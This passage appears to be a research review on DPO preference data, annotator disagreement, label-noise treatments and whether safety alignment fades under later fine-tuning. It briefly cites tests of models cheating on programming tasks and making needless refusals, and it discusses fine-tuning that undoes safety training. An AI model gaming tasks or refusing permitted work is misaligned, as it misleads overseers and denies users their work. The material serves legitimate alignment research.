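The most relevant evidence on minority values comes from classifiers of offensive posts. Anand and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's own label instead of the majority's. Overall, the model was more confident about labels that matched the majority. But on posts where an ordinary model had given the majority label a probability below 0.5, the annotator-level model was more confident about the dissenting labels. The researchers take this as a sign that it learned from minority votes, which majority labels leave out.

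That may be right, but much of the effect could come from how the posts were selected. With only two labels, an ordinary model that gives the majority label a probability below 0.5 must already favour the dissenting one. A more convincing test would be whether a model given the annotator's identity can predict that person's dissent on posts outside its training data.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared forgetting counts on preference pairs with individual annotators' votes. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, earlier work used data maps of preference datasets only to estimate model confidence and data quality.

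The closest results come from text classifiers, and they conflict. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that on SNLI, variability during training helped little in predicting human disagreement once the model's average confidence was taken into account. *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset about which answers to sensitive questions are acceptable, reports that the examples that were ambiguous for a classifier, as measured by variability, were closely related to those on which annotators disagreed. Its task is much more like judging preferences than SNLI's, which is about logic. But Swayamdipta and colleagues used a stricter test, because they looked at what variability adds to confidence.

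The data for a direct test already exists. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgements for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and Fang and colleagues list two more datasets with split votes, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. MultiPref would suit the purpose well because each pair has four human votes. An experiment could go like this:

1. For each pair, draw one of the four votes at random as the training label, and keep the other three to measure disagreement. This imitates an ordinary dataset with one label per pair.
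2. Run DPO about ten times with different random seeds, saving 20 evenly spaced checkpoints in each run.
3. Score every pair at every checkpoint, and count a forgetting event only when the margin clearly crosses zero.
4. Compare the counts for pairs on which annotators agreed, pairs on which they split and pairs they called a tie.
5. Repeat the comparison among pairs with similar average margins and similar differences in length.

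The last step matters most because small margins change sign more easily for any reason. A simple correlation between forgetting and disagreement might therefore show only that contested pairs have small margins. If the correlation disappeared among pairs with equal average margins, counting forgetting events would add no information beyond the margins. The researchers should also separately analyse pairs whose training label was a lone dissenting vote, since the theory predicts that the model will consistently get these pairs wrong.

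Asking the same annotators to label at least a few hundred pairs again a few weeks later would help separate mistakes from consistent disagreement. Training a larger model on the same data would show which pairs were unstable only because the smaller model couldn't learn them.

Even a real link might look weak, because four votes are a rough measure of what people think. If the public is evenly divided, four annotators will still all agree one time in eight.

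A real link between instability and disagreement might also be of little practical use. Suppose that 24% of pairs are contested, as in HelpSteer2, and that 40% of contested pairs are unstable, compared with 20% of the rest. Contested pairs would then make up 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.152), or 39%, of the unstable ones, so treating every unstable pair as contested would be wrong about 61% of the time.

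## Should unstable pairs be dropped, relabelled or kept?

A developer who finds an unstable pair can drop it, reverse its label, reduce its influence on training or leave it alone. No published study seems to have tried these treatments on pairs chosen for their forgetting events. The experiments below used preference pairs chosen by other criteria, such as response quality or how strongly a model disagreed with the label, so applying their results to unstable pairs is partly a guess.

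### Dropping pairs

Selective DPO drops the pairs that a model finds hardest, which improved chat answers but hurt mathematics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, choose their data before training starts. Their map resembles the data maps of text classifiers, but it scores responses and doesn't track training. In the main version, a response's score is its similarity to an answer by GPT-4o. For each prompt they then compute

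quality = average score of the responses

variability = variance of those scores

They set aside the most variable third of the prompts and split the rest in half by quality, which gives three equal groups. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length.

| Training data | SimPO | DPO |
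|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Random third | 4.9 | 13.5 |
| High variability | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Low variability, low quality | 5.2 | 11.6 |
| Low variability, high quality | 25.2 | 17.7 |
| Everything | 17.5 | 18.2 |

With SimPO, training on the best third of the data worked much better than training on the full dataset, while with DPO the results were nearly the same. The SimPO gain also depended on the model and on how the examples were scored. Mistral 7B reached 5.8% with the best third and 5.3% with the full dataset. When the examples were scored by GPT-4's ratings instead of similarity to a reference answer, Llama reached only 16.3% with the best third, slightly less than with the full dataset.

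The responses in the best group had similar scores, yet other work suggests that models learn little from pairs with small score gaps. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had each model write 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and built pairs from responses at set distances from the average score. Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above average and the rejected one was two below. The win rate was only 34.6% when the chosen response was at the same level but the rejected one was one standard deviation above average.

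Both results can hold because the experiments varied different things. Xiao and colleagues varied the gap while keeping the quality of the chosen response fixed. The groups in the Alignment Data Map differ in both quality and variability, and of the two low-variability groups, only the one with good responses did well. The gain therefore seems to come from good responses rather than small gaps. Xiao and colleagues also found that better chosen responses helped, provided the rejected response was bad enough.

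Another difference is that the responses in UltraFeedback came from other models, so a model can learn from a good chosen response even if the rejected one is nearly as good, whereas in the experiment with 200 responses the model could already write both responses in a pair. The low-variability groups also make up two-thirds of the data, so many of their pairs may still have a clear winner.

If an unstable pair is a near-tie, poor responses are probably a better reason to drop it than its instability, because the model has little to learn from two bad answers in either order. Two good answers may be worth keeping even if the model learns little from their order.

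### Flipping labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tried to find and correct mistaken labels. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different random orders, and measured each pair's preference strength:

preference strength = average over the ten models of [score(chosen) − score(rejected)]

A pair in which the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one offers it had a strength of 9.16, compared with 0.003 for a pair of near-identical questions about what kind of running plan the user wanted. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average preferred the rejected response even after being trained to prefer the chosen one.

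The researchers also had GPT-4 label a validation set. Its labels matched the original ones on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They then divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, but models trained on the same tenths with the labels flipped did much better.

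This shows that the weakest labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, but not that they are mistakes. In the earlier example with 90 warm labels and 10 blunt ones, a model trained only on the 10 would also do worse than chance. Flipping those 10 would raise the best margin for warmth from 2.20 to infinity, even though nobody's preference had changed. GPT-4's agreement doesn't show that the labels are mistakes either, because GPT-4's judgments may reflect the majority's taste.

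The ten models also give some indirect evidence about stability. Their scores varied most between models on pairs with very high or very negative strength, and least on pairs in between. A large variation in a pair's margin between runs is therefore not a sign that the pair is ambiguous, but when the margin is near zero, even a small variation can change which response the model favours.

Later work suggests that removing suspect pairs is usually safer than flipping them. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including a version of preference strength that uses eight reward models. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

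| Dataset | No cleaning | Weakest pairs removed | Weakest pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 |

Removing pairs did better than flipping their labels on three of the four datasets, but it clearly beat no cleaning only on HH-RLHF. The comparison with no cleaning also slightly favours both treatments, because Yeh and Li tried cleaning 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result.

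Flipping a pair's label can only help if the two responses are in the wrong order. When Yeh and Li examined 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither order is much use for such a prompt. If both responses are harmful, flipping only teaches the model to prefer the other harmful one.

The best method overall removed a pair when more than half of six public reward models rated the rejected response higher. It raised the average score on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the score rose from 6.32 to 8.48, whereas flipping the same pairs lowered it to 3.18. Removing only the pairs on which all six models rated the rejected response higher lowered it to 3.27, even though the best method removed those pairs too. These results are erratic enough that they need to be replicated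 before anyone relies on them for safety data.

### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Instead of deciding whether a label is right, a developer can estimate the chance that it is wrong and adjust the training signal. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a method of this kind called FA-DPO. It assumes that an annotator forms a true preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that something such as distraction then reverses the label with probability ε. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice, σ(reward margin), the loss becomes

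FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)]

A logistic regression estimates a separate ε for each pair from the lengths of the responses, their log-probabilities and the size of the reward margin. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

The table shows how strongly one update pushes the model towards the recorded choice, leaving out the constant β. A negative number means the update pushes the model away from that choice.

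| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Ordinary DPO | ε = 10% | ε = 50% | ε = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.01 |

Ordinary DPO pushes hard on pairs the model has not learned, which can undo pairs it has learned. In FA-DPO, even a 10% chance that a pair is mislabelled removes most of this push. FA-DPO might therefore reduce forgetting, although Xu and colleagues did not measure forgetting. It would also make correct but difficult pairs harder to learn.

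When 40% of UltraFeedback labels were flipped, Llama 3.1 8B reached a reward accuracy of 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO. But the researchers chose which labels to flip using a logistic regression on the same kind of features that FA-DPO uses, so the noise suited the method. Before adding the flips, they also removed pairs with small score gaps, which are the most likely to be ambiguous. In a test on a one-billion-parameter model with no added flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its answers were no better than DPO's.

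RE-PO, from Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead assumes that errors depend on the annotator. Each annotator has a reliability η, the chance that one of their labels matches the true preference. Training alternates between two steps, a procedure that statisticians call expectation-maximization. The first step computes w, the probability that each label is correct:

w = p × η / [p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)]

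The second step trains the model on the recorded choice with weight w and on the reverse choice with weight 1 − w. It also moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels.

When RE-PO uses the DPO loss, the push towards the recorded choice is w − p. This is the same push as in FA-DPO with ε equal to 1 − η, so the column for 10% also describes an annotator who is 90% reliable. If w is recalculated at every update and η is above 50%, w is always greater than p, so the push fades on labels that seem wrong but never reverses. Cao and colleagues write instead that training changes direction on such labels.

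On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, RE-PO raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5%, was for Mistral 7B on data without annotator identities, where the method treated all the labels as coming from a single annotator.

The method assumes each pair has one true preference, so it treats disagreement as unreliability. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to half of an annotator's choices and 10% to the other half, where the annotator sincerely disagrees with most people. If the model stays fixed, the estimated reliability settles at 50%. Then w equals p, and none of the annotator's labels has any effect, even those everyone agrees with.

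PLC-DPO adds the possibility that neither response is better. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, give each pair three weights, for a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. They start by comparing the pair's reward margin with recent margins:

z = (reward margin − running average) / running standard deviation

A high z favours "correct", a low z favours "flipped", and the weight for "tie" falls as z moves away from zero. The loss uses these three weights to combine ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and later corrections are weaker when no weight clearly dominates.

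Because z measures a pair's margin relative to the average, PLC-DPO can treat a pair as flipped even when the model ranks it correctly. For example, if the average margin and the standard deviation are both 1, a pair with a margin of 0.2 has a z of −0.8. If the three possibilities start with equal weight and z is used without rescaling, "flipped" then gets 71% of the weight. An unstable pair whose margin stays near zero while others grow is therefore likely to have its label reversed rather than be treated as a tie.

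The tie option has little effect. On MultiPref, its average weight was 0.08 when annotators agreed, 0.09 when they diverged and 0.10 when most of them called the pair a tie. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing it lowered the average win rate against DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the option to flip lowered it to 51.6%.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, a reward model rated PLC-DPO's answers above those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time. The advantage was large on HH-Golden (74.3%) and UltraFeedback (60.7%) but almost absent on two other datasets (50.6% and 50.2%). Cho and colleagues also tested RE-PO, which averaged 49.2% and so did not repeat its earlier gains. However, these datasets don't identify annotators, and a rival team chose the settings.

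PLC-DPO also risks reinforcing the model's own errors, since it uses the model's margins to choose which labels to reverse. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the method gave "flipped" an average weight of 0.47 on those pairs and 0.20 on the untouched ones. Some of the untouched labels may already have been wrong, but the method probably also trains the model against many correct ones.

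### Keeping everything

Reward model training can tolerate many random label errors. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy.

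The lower figure can mean that a model is only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50%. If the model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it leaves an accuracy of 55%.

Random flips do limited damage because they weaken a majority without reversing it. If 80% of people prefer response A and 30% of labels are flipped, 62% of the labels still favour A. Accuracy may barely change, but the best margin falls from 1.39 to 0.49. Shen, Sharma and Qin found the same pattern, with the models' probabilities moving towards 50% as they added noise. If the margin fluctuated as assumed earlier for divided votes, the chance of getting such a pair wrong at a given checkpoint would rise from 0.3% to 16%. Random errors could therefore make many uncontroversial pairs unstable even while average accuracy stays high.

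Real disagreement is rarely spread evenly. Suppose everyone would choose A, but 60% of labels are reversed on half the topics and none on the other half. The overall rate is still 30%, but the model will learn the wrong order on half the topics. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, where the chance of a flip depended on features of the pair, reversing 30% of UltraFeedback labels cut the DPO model's accuracy from 68.2% to 55.4%. In another experiment on that dataset, reward models kept at least 93% of their accuracy when the same share of labels was flipped at random. The two experiments used different kinds of model, so the pattern of flips may explain only part of the difference.

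Random flips also assume a correct label to recover, and there may be none when people want different things.

### What filtering can remove

Filters that remove pairs because a model or most annotators disagree with them will tend to remove minority views. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that this loss matters most for judgements about toxicity and safety, where people's experience shapes what they consider harmful. The majority may also be less informed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, cites work arguing that a majority vote can be systematically wrong when few annotators belong to the group a statement targets.

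Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured a drawback of this kind in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts, with about three people per response. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models with DPO on each version.

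| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement removed most of the benefit, but also most of the data, since people disagreed on about 85% of the responses. Comparing the average rating with the majority rating is fairer, because both give one label per response. The average did much better, probably because it still reflects a lone rater who found a response very toxic. However, GPT-4o-mini judged the toxicity of the final models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with minority views were happier with the answers.

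The best argument against keeping every label out of respect for disagreement is that doing so also keeps the errors, which harm everyone, including minorities. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that raising the share of flipped labels by 10% can cut a model's win rate by 30%. Ten careless labels would also hurt a group that supplied 50 of the pairs more than one that supplied 5,000.

This is a good argument for removing errors, but not for removing every pair whose label a model fails to predict. Difficult safety cases need particular care, since a refusal that most annotators consider excessive may be the right answer to a rare but dangerous request. Before deleting such a pair, a developer could ask the annotator to recheck it, or at least check whether the dissenting labels come mainly from one group of annotators. These checks require individual votes, which *From Noise to Signal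 to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges dataset makers to publish.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

The table applies these results to unstable pairs. Every row involves some inference, because the experiments did not select pairs by forgetting events.

| Suspected cause | Treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Error that the annotator confirms | Correct the label | Inference |
| Likely error, but nobody to ask | Remove the pair or reduce its weight | Tested on pairs that models flagged, with mixed results |
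| Unclear prompt or two bad responses | Remove the pair or rewrite the prompt | Removal partly tested, rewriting is inference |
| Two equally good responses | Keep the pair with a low weight | Mostly inference, as the tie option in PLC-DPO had little effect |
| Sincere disagreement | Keep every vote, or state the relevant preference in the prompt | Partly tested on toxicity ratings and synthetic opinions |
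| Pair too hard for the model | Leave it out for this model and try it on a larger one | Tested on pairs with high validation loss, at a cost in mathematics |
| Chance order of the training data | Keep the pair | Inference |

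## Is alignment learned late in training easier to lose?

"Late" can mean that a model learns a particular preference pair near the end of a training run, or that developers train a whole objective, such as harmlessness, in the last of several stages. Findings about one are weak evidence about the other, because a pair learned late in a run comes from the same data as the pairs learned early, while a late stage brings new data and often a new goal.

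### Pairs learned late in one run

Image classifiers had a moderate tendency to forget the images they learned late. The closest evidence for language models comes from *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two-option questions, made it forget by training it on random answers to the same questions, and then trained it on the correct answers again. An example counted as forgotten once the model's confidence in the correct answer fell to 60%, and as learned once it rose back to 60%. The examples the model learned first were typically the last it forgot, with a modest but consistent correlation across tasks.

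The researchers measured learning speed after the forgetting had occurred, so slow learning can't have caused the loss, and the result doesn't support the idea that late learning is insecure. More likely, some examples are hard for the model to learn and easy to disturb, whenever they appear in training. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas also found that the model's confidence in an answer did not predict whether it would forget that answer.

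Late learning was an unreliable sign in image classifiers too, since in the second-split experiments they kept some late-learned images and quickly lost others.

A better test of timing would show a model the same material early or late in training. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a saved language model on one extra batch of text and then resumed ordinary training. The model's memory of the batch faded quickly at first and then levelled off. Larger models retained more, but the final level was not sensitive to where the batch came in the order of the data. Memorizing text is not the same as learning a preference, so this is only indirect evidence that alignment learned late is no easier to lose.

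Counting forgetting events in a DPO run would make late learning look safe. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of forgetting any learned pair between one checkpoint and the next. In a run with 20 checkpoints, a pair learned at checkpoint 2 has a 60% chance of at least one forgetting event, while a pair learned at checkpoint 19 has a 5% chance. A fair comparison would follow every pair for the same number of updates after the model learns it, and would match pairs by reward margin, since small margins flip easily.

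If anything, material learned earlier is more at risk of being lost. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on its collected programming answers in their original order, it fitted the current batch about as well as a model trained in shuffled order, but its fit to earlier batches slowly got worse. The shuffled model kept a better fit to those batches.

### Objectives trained last

Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on two objectives, one after the other. They did this on four datasets, trying both orders on each. They updated only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights equal to about 1% of the model's parameters. Each stage was a single pass through at most 9,000 pairs.

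The table gives reward accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent. Accuracy starts at 50. The last column gives accuracy on one objective after the model trained only on the other objective from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Objective | Trained first, before stage 2 | Trained first, after stage 2 | Trained last | Only the other objective trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 41.1 |
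| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 57.8 | 38.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1 | 80.1 | 83.9 | 45.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 51.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 73.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 51.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 84.3 |

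The order in which the objectives were trained made little difference to the final model. Moving an objective from first to last changed its final accuracy by between −1.7 and +3.8 percentage points, while accuracy differed by nearly 40 points between objectives.

The objective trained last looks secure partly because no training followed it. Harmlessness on HH-RLHF fell 5.6 points when helpfulness training came next, but when harmlessness was trained last, no later stage could lower it. None of these runs had a third stage, so we can't tell from them which objective would have lost less with further training.

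An objective trained last can also start from a score that earlier training has lowered. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training alone lowered harmlessness to 41.1%. Harmlessness training then raised it by 18.6 points, slightly more than the 17.0 points gained in a fresh model, but the final score was still only 59.7%.

The last column of the table predicts the losses well. In the three cases where training on the other objective alone gave at least 73.5%, the first objective held steady or improved in stage 2. In the other five, where it gave 51.4% or less, the first objective lost between 5.6 and 10.7 points. It makes sense that a later stage does little harm to an objective it would have taught anyway, but these eight results come from one model and one random seed, so the pattern may not hold generally.

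The strength of the original signal probably also matters. After the first stage, the average reward margin for harmlessness was 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.9 on HH-RLHF. With the β of 0.3 used here, this means training had widened the average log-probability gap by about 47 nats on PKU-SafeRLHF and 3 on HH-RLHF. A later loss of 5 nats would therefore erase the average gain on HH-RLHF but only about a tenth of the gain on PKU-SafeRLHF.

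Strength can't be the whole explanation, though. Verbosity lost 6 points despite an accuracy of 86.1%, while honesty started lower and gained. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness had the advantage of both large margins and helpfulness data that mostly favoured benign answers.

### Which pairs changed

Bhandari and colleagues also divided the held-out pairs into quarters by their length-normalized margin after the first stage. The table shows the average change in this margin during the second stage for four of the eight runs.

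| First objective, then second | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction following | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

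In the first row, the pairs that the model had favoured most strongly lost the most, and the lowest quarter lost nothing on average. If later training mainly eroded weak preferences, the lowest quarter should have lost the most. In the last two rows, the most strongly favoured pairs gained the most.

Some of the loss in the first row may be regression to the mean, since pairs with unusually high margins after one stage tend to have less extreme ones after the next. The sorting also doesn't measure how late a pair was learned. The length-normalized margin includes any preference the model had before DPO, so a pair in the highest quarter may not be one the model learned early in DPO. A fall in the margin is a forgetting event only if it takes the margin below zero.

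Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the losses occur because the second objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the first. They compared the gradients of the current and earlier objectives using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Its average ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight runs. The adapter's overall movement in the second stage was also nearly perpendicular to its position after the first. The researchers conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause, and suggest drift or the absence of the earlier data instead.

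This measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cosine was only +0.004 even in a run where training on honesty clearly improved instruction following on UltraFeedback. In a space with 84 million dimensions, two gradients can be almost at right angles even when one objective helps or harms the other. Comparing two batches from the same objective would show how high the cosine gets when there is no conflict.

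### Values that preference training leaves alone

Preference training is itself a late stage, since it usually follows supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how each stage changes the opinions a model expresses. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

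Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early and often strongly. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. It nearly reached this peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became 15 points more likely to answer supportively when trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. The stances matched the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

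Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it. On UltraFeedback, SimPO made answers about climate change 27 points more supportive, a larger shift than Alpaca produced on immigration. DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics they tabulate.

The researchers suspected that the data was responsible, because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually differ in style and length but express similar values. So they had a language model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive responses were the chosen ones, DPO made the 3-billion-parameter Llama model 53 points more supportive on immigration. SimPO moved it by 15 points, and PPO hardly moved it, though a weaker KL penalty allowed larger shifts.

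When the opposing responses were the chosen ones, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward them. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO learns more from responses the reference model already finds likely. But the DPO loss gives every pair the same starting weight, regardless of which response the reference model prefers. The same asymmetry could appear even if training shifted the model equally in both directions. If a model is supportive 80% of the time, shifting the log-odds by 1 makes it supportive either 92% or 60% of the time, so support remains the majority view in both cases.

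In these experiments, preference training always came last. Whether it overrode the earlier values depended on the algorithm and on how much the two responses in each pair differed in the values they expressed.

Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a similar pattern in the company's models. They gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the production models, which had further training. The two sets scored similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers warn against assuming that this holds for other model families.

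If later training stages add few safety properties, there is little alignment learned late to lose. The earlier stage can still be hard to control, however. In a follow-up, the same Google DeepMind team reports that removing fine-tuning examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly.

### The pull of pre-training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that alignment learned late in training is easily lost. It claims that language models are elastic, meaning that an aligned model tends to return to its pre-trained behaviour when someone fine-tunes it further.

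Their argument treats a model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts text well can also store it in a short code, because likely words need fewer bits. The researchers represent each dataset as a tree of possible answers, in which every branch has a probability, and assume that a model can capture only the top levels of the tree. When a model trains on several datasets, the branches of the combined tree have averaged probabilities:

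combined probability = Σ (size of dataset i × probability in dataset i) / Σ (size of dataset i)

The largest dataset dominates this average. Ji and colleagues then add a small amount of new data and work out how much worse the model compresses the old datasets. If the pre-training data is k times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about k times as fast, up to a constant factor. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weakest spring furthest:

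size of dataset × change in KL divergence from that dataset = the same for every dataset

An alignment dataset one ten-thousandth the size of the pre-training data would therefore move about ten thousand times as far.

This theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter. The alignment dataset is vulnerable because it is small, and it would be just as vulnerable if it had come first. In real fine-tuning, however, the model trains only on the new data. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which the researchers name as its main theoretical limitation.

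### What the elasticity experiments found

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to return a model to an earlier stage of training than to move it to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points. They then trained later checkpoints on answers generated by earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers generated by later ones. The loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

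The loss may be lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers were more predictable, which would lower it for any model trained on them, rather than because the model tends to return to its earlier state. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss on its own answers would help separate the two explanations.

Another set of experiments tested how quickly models lose alignment. The researchers first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers to risky questions), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. The film-review result also held when the second stage used DPO with reversed labels instead of supervised fine-tuning.

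These second-stage examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, so the results don't show that alignment fades under any further training. The effect also isn't limited to good behaviour. When Ji and colleagues trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, the models again changed back quickly.

### What a pull towards pre-training leaves out

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of the same rebound. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. They show that a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes S in proportion to

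S × (1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

The drive depends on whether the new training data resembles the model's aligned answers or its misaligned ones. The rebound depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest version, where training on one token doesn't affect similar tokens,

rebound = −S × N₊ + (1 − S) × N₋

N₊ measures how narrow the aligned answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, so it is 1 if the model always picks the same token and 0.1 if it picks evenly among ten. N₋ is the same measure for misaligned answers.

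Suppose S is 0.9 and N₋ is 0.1. If the model always refuses in the same words (N₊ = 1), the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it chooses evenly among ten ways of refusing (N₊ = 0.1), the rebound is −0.08. For a mostly misaligned model with narrow misaligned answers, where S is 0.1, N₋ is 1 and N₊ is 0.1, the rebound is +0.89, which favours alignment.

The experiments broadly supported this. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on harmless data. In another test, the researchers made four versions of the same kind of safety data, ranging from a fixed template to answers in varied styles. Models trained on the narrower versions became unsafe faster during later training, even when they started equally safe. This also happened when the later data was Alpaca, which is unrelated to safety. All the models learned to be safe at the same stage, so the diversity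 of the data explains the difference better than lateness does.

Narrowness may also explain why alignment training sometimes seems to disappear in a new situation. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In such cases the model may have lost nothing, because the training never affected its behaviour in the new situation.

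Huang and colleagues also provide the best objection to elasticity. They aligned models for different lengths of time, reversed the training until every model scored about as it had at the start, and then trained them on the alignment data again. Models that had first been aligned for longer relearned faster. A pull towards pre-training can't explain this, because the models had similar scores before retraining but relearned at different speeds. The effect also applies to misbehaviour, so a model trained to misbehave and then repaired can quickly go wrong again. The theory and experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers leave DPO to future work.

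Some lost behaviour is suppressed rather than erased. After Zhang, Choshen and Andreas trained a model to answer at random, a simple classifier could still find the right answers from the model's internal states. These traces may not last, though. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on data that lacked some of its rules. At first they relearned most of the missing rules much faster than a new network could learn them, but they lost this advantage after long enough fine-tuning.

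### Single examples that undo alignment

Elasticity is a claim about whole datasets, which Bach, Nguyen and colleagues extended to individual training examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They suspected that the examples requiring the largest changes to an aligned model are the ones that push it back towards its pre-trained state.

To test this, they computed the size of the gradient for each of about 15,000 harmless instructions and fine-tuned two aligned models on different selections of 3,000 of them. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that the model complied with. The last two columns give the KL divergence from the pre-trained and aligned versions of the model.

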